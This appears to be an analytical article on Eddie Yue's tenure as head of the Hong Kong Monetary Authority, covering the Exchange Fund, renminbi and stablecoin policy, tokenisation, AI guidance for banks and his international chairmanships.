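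Yue called the fourth quarter difficult when he presented these results on 6 November. In Now財經's *【外匯基金】金管局：第4季餘下時間仍充滿較多不確定* (2026), he compared the fund to a very large ship and asked people to judge it over five to ten years. He also said the HKMA had been reducing the share of US dollar assets since late 2025. That share was 79.5 per cent at the end of 2025, and the currency link limits how far it can fall. The fund had assets of HK$4,329.3 billion at the end of October 2026, and the monetary base was HK$2,094.7 billion (陳, 2026, *外匯基金十月總資產增至43,293億港元*), so nearly half of the fund must stay in US dollars as backing.

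### The government's verdict in 2024

In his statement on the reappointment, Paul Chan credited the HKMA under Yue with having "maintained the stability of Hong Kong's money market and banking system". He also praised its work on the renminbi, financial technology, mutual market access and loans for small businesses. Chan had appointed Yue five years earlier and was reappointing him, so his praise is better evidence of why he made the decision than of how well Yue had performed. He also described much of this work as done under the government's "leadership and steer" or on its instructions, so it is hard to treat as Yue's own policy.

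Outside evidence supports Chan's view on stability. The exchange rate stayed inside its band through the protests, the pandemic and the steepest rise in US interest rates for decades. The International Monetary Fund, which regularly reviews Hong Kong's economy, has repeatedly endorsed the currency link, though it was judging the system rather than Yue's management of it.

The case is weaker for the Exchange Fund, whose income Chan called "commensurate with its investment objectives". The fund returned about 2.5 per cent a year from 2020 to 2023, the four full years he could have been considering. One of its objectives is to help preserve its long-term purchasing power, and its return was slightly above the average 2 per cent annual rise in Hong Kong's consumer prices since 1994.

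In his response (HKMA 2024), Yue thanked his colleagues and put monetary and financial stability first among the aims of his second term. He also promised closer links with mainland markets, a larger role for Hong Kong in the offshore renminbi business, and more work on financial technology and sustainable finance.

### Renminbi lending and mainland rules

Much of Yue's second term has focused on the renminbi. In February 2025 the HKMA opened a facility that gave 40 banks access to 100 billion yuan to lend to customers at a stable and fairly low cost. It doubled the amount in February 2026. *Hong Kong yuan facility to expand 150% to US$73.6b* (Yiu, 2026) reported that on 7 July Yue announced a further increase to 500 billion yuan from 10 July. Banks would also be able to borrow for two to three years, up from a maximum of one.

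Yue said that banks had used up the existing 200 billion yuan quota and that their clients in 12 jurisdictions wanted more. He expected the money to reach borrowers in Hong Kong, South-East Asia, the Middle East and Europe. Full use of the quota shows demand for renminbi at the price the HKMA offered, but not how much of that demand would remain at market rates.

On 22 May 2026 eight mainland departments published a plan to eliminate illegal cross-border securities, futures and fund business within two years. The HKMA told banks the same day to tighten their checks on new accounts, and banks began asking clients to declare that money sent to Hong Kong came from lawful sources. In China Daily's *HKMA chief* (2026), Yue said the campaign would strengthen Hong Kong as a financial centre, because no such centre would tolerate illegal business. He expected no significant effect on the city's wealth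 management industry. He was speaking less than three weeks after the plan was published, to a newspaper owned by the Chinese state.

### Stablecoins and tokenised debt

A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer promises to keep it equal in value to something else, usually a currency. Hong Kong's Stablecoins Ordinance took effect in August 2025 and requires issuers to have a licence from the Monetary Authority. Yue therefore legally decides each application, although his staff assess it.

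Yue approved very few applicants for stablecoin issuer licences. RTHK (2026) reported that the HKMA had assessed 36 applicants from the first round, which closed on 30 September 2025. On 10 April 2026, the HKMA's *Granting of stablecoin issuer licences* (2026) named two licensees: HSBC and Anchorpoint Financial, a joint venture backed by Standard Chartered. Yue called the licences "an important milestone" and hoped that regulated stablecoins would "address pain points in financial and economic activities". HSBC and Standard Chartered already print Hong Kong banknotes, so the first round favoured institutions the HKMA knew well. This lowers the risk of a failure but leaves less room for newcomers.

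Early use was modest. HSBC launched its RedCoin on 23 October through its payment app PayMe, and by early November the coin had 50,000 users, according to China Money Network's *Hong Kong Expands Tokenized Debt Trials with Regulated Stablecoins* (2026). That is about 1.5 per cent of PayMe's users in Hong Kong, and it does not measure how often those 50,000 people pay with the coin. There were still only two licensed issuers.

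The HKMA has moved faster on tokenisation, which means recording assets such as bonds or bank deposits as digital tokens. Its Project Ensemble, which began in March 2024, tests ways for banks to exchange tokenised assets and the money that pays for them. The first transactions with real value took place in November 2025. From 2 November 2026 banks could settle at any hour. Before then, some payments had to wait for the ordinary settlement system to open. Dealers have also made trial trades in tokenised Exchange Fund Bills, the HKMA's short-term debt. The HKMA plans to add regulated stablecoins to these trials but has not set a date.

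Central Banking's *Hong Kong to explore stablecoin use cases with Malaysia* (2026) reported on 6 October that the HKMA and Malaysia's central bank would work together on stablecoins, tokenisation and the use of local currencies. On 25 November 2026, the HKMA launched a platform for tokenised debt securities. Shen's *Hong Kong Monetary Authority launches digital asset platform for tokenized debt securities* (2026) lists HSBC, Standard Chartered, Bank of China (Hong Kong) and DBS among the platform's first ten direct participants.

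### Artificial intelligence

The HKMA issued its first principles for banks' use of AI in November 2019, a month after Yue took over. In August 2024 it added guidance on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Banks were to keep a person involved in decisions during the early stages and, where practicable, let customers opt out and ask for human help. The same month it announced a sandbox with Cyberport, a government-owned technology park, where banks could try out generative AI under supervision before using it more widely. The first group, chosen that December, had ten banks with 15 projects in areas such as fraud detection and customer service.

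Yue's own warnings have been mainly about AI as an investment. Lo reported that, on a radio programme on 5 July 2026, Yue said AI companies were funding more of their expansion with debt, through private credit and corporate bonds, and that nobody knew whether the technology would earn a good return. He worried most about a "stacking of risks", in which share prices fell as geopolitical events revived fears of inflation and higher interest rates. He wanted banks to keep strong capital buffers and to prepare for quantum computers that could break the encryption protecting financial systems. Google had warned in March that this might be possible for some systems by 2029. 东方财富网's *香港外汇基金三季度收入环比降83% 余伟文提示AI估值回调风险* (2026) reported that by November Yue was also pointing to resistance to data centres in some US states. He said that if demand for AI disappointed, loans already made to the industry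 could go bad and its share prices could fall sharply.

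## International central-banking roles

Since becoming Chief Executive, Yue has chaired or co-chaired three international groups of central bankers and regulators:

- the governors' meeting of EMEAP, the Executives' Meeting of East Asia-Pacific Central Banks, in 2020
- RCG Asia, the regional consultative group of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), from July 2023 to June 2025
- the EME Governors' Meeting, where central bank governors from major emerging market economies meet at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), from September 2023 to August 2026

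He no longer holds any of these posts. All three groups exist for discussion and cooperation. Their chairs can steer the agenda and the debate but cannot make binding rules.

### The HKMA's memberships

The HKMA has its own seat in some international bodies and joins others as part of China's delegation. The HKMA's *Participation in Multilateral Agencies & International Forums* lists the main bodies.

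| Body | What it does | The HKMA's place in it |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | Brings central banks together and acts as their bank | Member since 1996 |
| Basel Committee on Banking Supervision | Sets standards for banks | Member since June 2009 |
| FSB | Coordinates financial authorities and standard setters | Member, with a seat in the Plenary |
| EMEAP | Links 11 central banks in East Asia and the Pacific | Member |
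| Chiang Mai Initiative Multilateralisation | Provides US dollars to Asian economies that run short of them | Party to the agreement |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF), World Bank, G20 | Lending, development and economic cooperation | Takes part in China's delegation |

Separately from the delegation, the HKMA also takes part in an arrangement to lend to the IMF if needed. It supports Hong Kong's own membership of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and of APEC, the Asia-Pacific trade and economic forum. Yue's three chairmanships were all in bodies where the HKMA has its own seat.

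A regional co-chair has little formal power under the FSB's rules. Under the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012), only the Plenary, the meeting of all members, can take decisions, and it does so by consensus. Members commit to international financial standards, but the charter creates no legal obligations. The regional groups discuss FSB initiatives, promote them locally and pass on their members' views. They work under an operational framework that the Plenary approves, according to the FSB.

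### Before 2019, and EMEAP in 2020

Yue probably attended many international meetings before he chaired one, since he was in charge of the HKMA's external affairs from 2013 at the latest and EMEAP's deputy governors meet twice a year. But his official EMEAP biography, *Eddie YUE, JP*, lists no international post from those years.

Two HKMA roles from that time could be mistaken for Yue's. Norman Chan co-chaired RCG Asia from July 2015 to June 2017, and Yue's staff probably helped Chan prepare. The HKMA chaired EMEAP's Working Group on Financial Markets from 2018 to 2024, according to the *International Financial Centre* chapter of its annual report for 2024. The chapter does not name the person who chaired the group, so it does not show that Yue did.

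Yue's first documented international chairmanship came in 2020, when the HKMA hosted EMEAP's annual governors' meeting. The host seems to chair the meeting, and members take turns hosting. The HKMA had hosted in 1999 and 2009, and Australia's central bank offered to host in 2021. Yue therefore probably chaired because it was the HKMA's turn, rather than as a personal distinction.

Because of the pandemic, Yue held the meeting by video in two sessions. At the first, on 19 August, the governors discussed how long they could sustain their emergency measures. They also approved publication of a study on US dollar funding in the region, according to HKMA's *25th EMEAP (Executives’ Meeting of East Asia-Pacific Central Banks) Governors’ Meeting* (2020). The study examined how the use of the dollar in regional finance was changing and how this affected financial stability. It is the clearest published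 result of any meeting Yue chaired, although the governors approved it together and Yue's own contribution is unknown.

At the second session, on 16 November, the governors discussed how policy could help economies restructure after the pandemic and compared their own efforts to use more digital technology, according to the HKMA's *25th EMEAP (Executives’ Meeting of East Asia-Pacific Central Banks) Governors’ Meeting* (2020). Officials from the IMF and the BIS joined both sessions.

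### Why Yue took two chairs in 2023

Yue took on the RCG Asia and BIS roles within two months of each other. In his *Keynote Speech at the Bloomberg Global Regulatory Forum 2023* on 31 October (Yue, 2023), he said he hoped to use both positions "to better communicate the voices of Asian economies" and wanted Asia's part in setting international standards to match its growing economic and intellectual contribution.

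He gave a fuller account in an article published on 23 November (HKMA, 2023). He wrote that Hong Kong is especially exposed to events and rules abroad because many of its financial institutions come from elsewhere. Taking part in international bodies gave the HKMA a say in policies that Hong Kong might later have to apply. He also thought the HKMA had a responsibility to keep other Asian authorities informed, since the region's financial systems were at different stages of development.

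Yue also wrote in the article that the appointments recognised the HKMA's contribution and would "help raise Hong Kong's profile in the global regulatory community". That month he told the South China Morning Post that he wanted the HKMA to have "greater visibility on the global stage", according to Yiu in *30 years of HKMA*.

These aims fit RCG Asia better than the BIS meeting, because RCG Asia is a regional group whose purpose includes speaking up for Asia. The BIS meeting also includes governors from Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and Europe, and its chair has to give their concerns equal attention. In his statement when the BIS appointment became public, Yue spoke of emerging economies in general and did not single out Asia.

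Yue also wrote that financial supervisors remained "highly professional and collaborative" even as geopolitics affected other dealings between governments. At least one large exception was Russia, an FSB member whose authorities had agreed not to take part in FSB meetings, according to the FSB's *RCG Co-Chairs*, a list that covers Yue's term.

### The EME Governors' Meeting

The governors meet three times a year, so Yue's three-year term would have covered about nine meetings. According to the Hong Kong Government's *Chief Executive of HKMA, Mr Eddie Yue, appointed as Chair* (2023), the governors discuss economic and financial risks, structural changes in the world economy and the policy choices facing central banks.

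His term began on 1 September 2023, when he succeeded Luiz Awazu Pereira da Silva, who retired as Deputy General Manager of the BIS and had earlier been a deputy governor of Brazil's central bank. The chair passed from a BIS official to the serving head of a member institution. A veteran banker quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong set for greater role in international banking* saw the choice as an endorsement of the city's leadership. Choosing Yue to chair a meeting suggests that other central banks trusted him to run the discussion, but it was not a judgement on Hong Kong's government.

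On 12 May 2026 the BIS named Gabriel Galípolo, Governor of the Central Bank of Brazil, as the next chair, for a three-year term starting on 1 September (BIS 2026). Yue had served the full term announced in 2023. Biographies that still describe him as chair are out of date.

The BIS calls the meeting "a venue for the exchange of views". In its 2023 and 2026 announcements, it thanked the outgoing chairs for their leadership but mentioned no decision or publication from the meeting. Yue may have influenced other governors in these discussions, but no published result shows it.

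### RCG Asia

The FSB created six regional groups in 2011 to reach countries outside its membership. One of them, RCG Asia, covers 17 jurisdictions. Eight are FSB members: Australia, China, Hong Kong, India, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The other nine are Brunei, Cambodia, Malaysia, New Zealand, Pakistan, the Philippines, Sri Lanka, Thailand and Vietnam. Through the group, these nine can regularly question or comment on FSB policies that they have no vote on.

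The FSB's *Regional Consultative Groups (RCGs)* explains that each group has one co-chair from an FSB member and one from a non-member. Yue became the member co-chair on 8 July 2023, a week after the term of M. Rajeshwar Rao of the Reserve Bank of India ended. P. Nandalal Weerasinghe, Governor of the Central Bank of Sri Lanka, became the non-member co-chair on 14 August. Yue's and Weerasinghe's terms both ended on 30 June 2025.

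They led four meetings, two in each co-chair's home city.

| Date | Place | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2023 | Hong Kong | Higher interest rates, lending outside banks, banks' holdings of government debt, crypto-assets |
| April 2024 | Colombo | Crypto-assets, artificial intelligence, climate risks, cross-border payments |
| 16 October 2024 | Hong Kong | Crypto-assets, tokenisation, artificial intelligence, technology failures, fraud, failing banks |
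| 22 May 2025 | Colombo | Financial vulnerabilities, cross-border payments, lending outside banks |

The first meeting dealt with two risks that rising interest rates had made worse. One was that tighter financial conditions could cause trouble outside the banking system, where investment funds and other non-banks were by then providing about as much finance worldwide as banks (FSB, 2023). The other was that banks in some developing economies held large amounts of their own governments' bonds. If a government struggles to pay its debts, its bonds lose value and the banks lose money. If the banks then need a rescue, the government has to borrow even more.

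Members also compared their progress in regulating crypto-assets. The FSB had just finished its global framework for these assets, and the group discussed sharing data and training so that members could apply the framework consistently.

By April 2024 members had moved on to discussing how to promote that crypto-asset framework across the region. According to FSB (2024), they also discussed the growing use of AI in finance and how it could affect financial stability. They described how they supervised climate risks to banks and used transition plans, which set out how a firm will adapt to a lower-carbon economy. They also looked for ways to make cross-border payments faster, cheaper and more transparent.

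AI came up again on 15 October 2024, at a workshop on AI, crypto-assets and tokenisation that RCG Asia held with the Asia-Pacific committee of IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators. The FSB published conclusions about crypto but none about AI (FSB, 2024). It reported that new rules had led to more exchanges, which split trading between jurisdictions, and that regulated firms faced competition from firms outside the rules. The HKMA's Project Noor, an international effort to develop tools for checking banks' AI models, began in August 2025, after Yue's term as co-chair.

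At the full meeting the next day, members discussed the failure of CrowdStrike's security software that July, which had shown how a fault at one supplier could disrupt many businesses, and FSB guidance on managing such suppliers. They also considered cooperation against fraud and changes to their plans for failing banks after the banking turmoil of 2023.

The last meeting of the Financial Stability Board's (FSB) Regional Consultative Group for Asia under Yue and Weerasinghe, in May 2025, again covered payments and non-bank lending. The FSB published only a short note on the meeting, but Buzzer.lk's *CBSL hosted the FSB RCG Asia meeting in Colombo* confirms that both men co-chaired it.

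Michele Bullock, Governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia, and Pham Thanh Ha, a deputy governor of the State Bank of Vietnam, were co-chairs by the time of the Sydney meeting on 7–8 October 2025, according to the State Bank of Vietnam. Yue remains an ordinary member of the group, according to the FSB's current list.

### Did Yue change what RCG Asia did?

The joint workshop with the securities regulators is the most distinctive event of Yue's term at RCG Asia. Members supported more work of that kind, but in its published accounts of the four meetings, the FSB does not attribute any idea to an individual member, including Yue.

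Much of the agenda probably came from the FSB's global programme. Crypto-assets, cross-border payments and non-bank lending were all FSB projects, and several of the same subjects came up after Yue left. The Sydney meeting covered stablecoins and technology failures (FSB, 2025), and the next one, in Hanoi in April 2026, covered stablecoins and cross-border payments (FSB, 2026). A different co-chair in 2023 might well have overseen similar meetings.

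Yue wanted a larger role for Asia, and one visible step towards it came in December 2024, when the FSB held its Plenary in Hong Kong, the first in Asia since 2016. More than 50 leaders and senior officials attended, and the agenda included issues for emerging and developing economies. The HKMA hosted the meeting but did not attribute its location to Yue's chairmanship. Yue co-chaired a regional group, not the FSB, so the Plenary's decisions should not be treated as his.

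### Hong Kong as host

The HKMA also organises international meetings. On 27 and 28 November 2023 it held a conference with the BIS to mark the HKMA's 30th anniversary and the 25th of the BIS's Asian office in Hong Kong. According to HKMA (2023), more than 300 people came, including over 20 current and former central bank governors. It was the first large gathering of governors in the city since the pandemic. RCG Asia met in Hong Kong the day after the conference ended.

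Yue gave the welcoming remarks. Speakers discussed persistent inflation, interest rates that might stay high, lessons from past crises and the effect of new technology on money. Agustín Carstens, then head of the BIS, attributed the relative success of many Asian central banks against inflation to decades of work on their policy frameworks. The conference gave Yue some of the visibility he wanted, but its value lay in the discussions and contacts. The HKMA announced no agreement from it.

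Yue made more specific proposals at the ASEAN+3 Economic Cooperation and Financial Stability Forum on 25 November 2025. ASEAN+3 is the Association of Southeast Asian Nations plus China, Japan and South Korea. Its economic research office, AMRO, organised the forum with the HKMA and the BIS, and Hong Kong hosted it for the first time (AMRO, 2025).

In *Opening remarks* (2025), Yue said that the region had coped well with higher tariffs but still faced risks from weaker trade ties, ageing populations and the rise of AI. He called for closer cooperation in three areas, including digital trade, where electronic documents and cargo data could make it easier for small companies to get finance. He invited other authorities to join the HKMA's existing projects of this kind.

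Yue also called for wider use of local currencies. Most bonds issued in the region were already in local currencies, he said, but companies still priced most of their trade in foreign ones. He wanted deeper local capital markets, better tools for managing currency risk and payment systems that worked across borders. Hong Kong had linked its Faster Payment System with those of Thailand and the mainland. Yue also mentioned a platform that the HKMA had built with other central banks for payments in central bank digital currencies, which are electronic forms of the money that central banks issue. This was almost certainly mBridge, whose other developers were the central banks of China, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. These proposals would help the region rely less on the US dollar and bring business to Hong Kong as a centre for the renminbi.

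Yue's third proposal was to strengthen the Chiang Mai Initiative, which lets members short of US dollars obtain them through currency swaps. He wanted it to be able to respond very quickly in a crisis. As host, he could argue for this, but the other parties would have to agree to any change.
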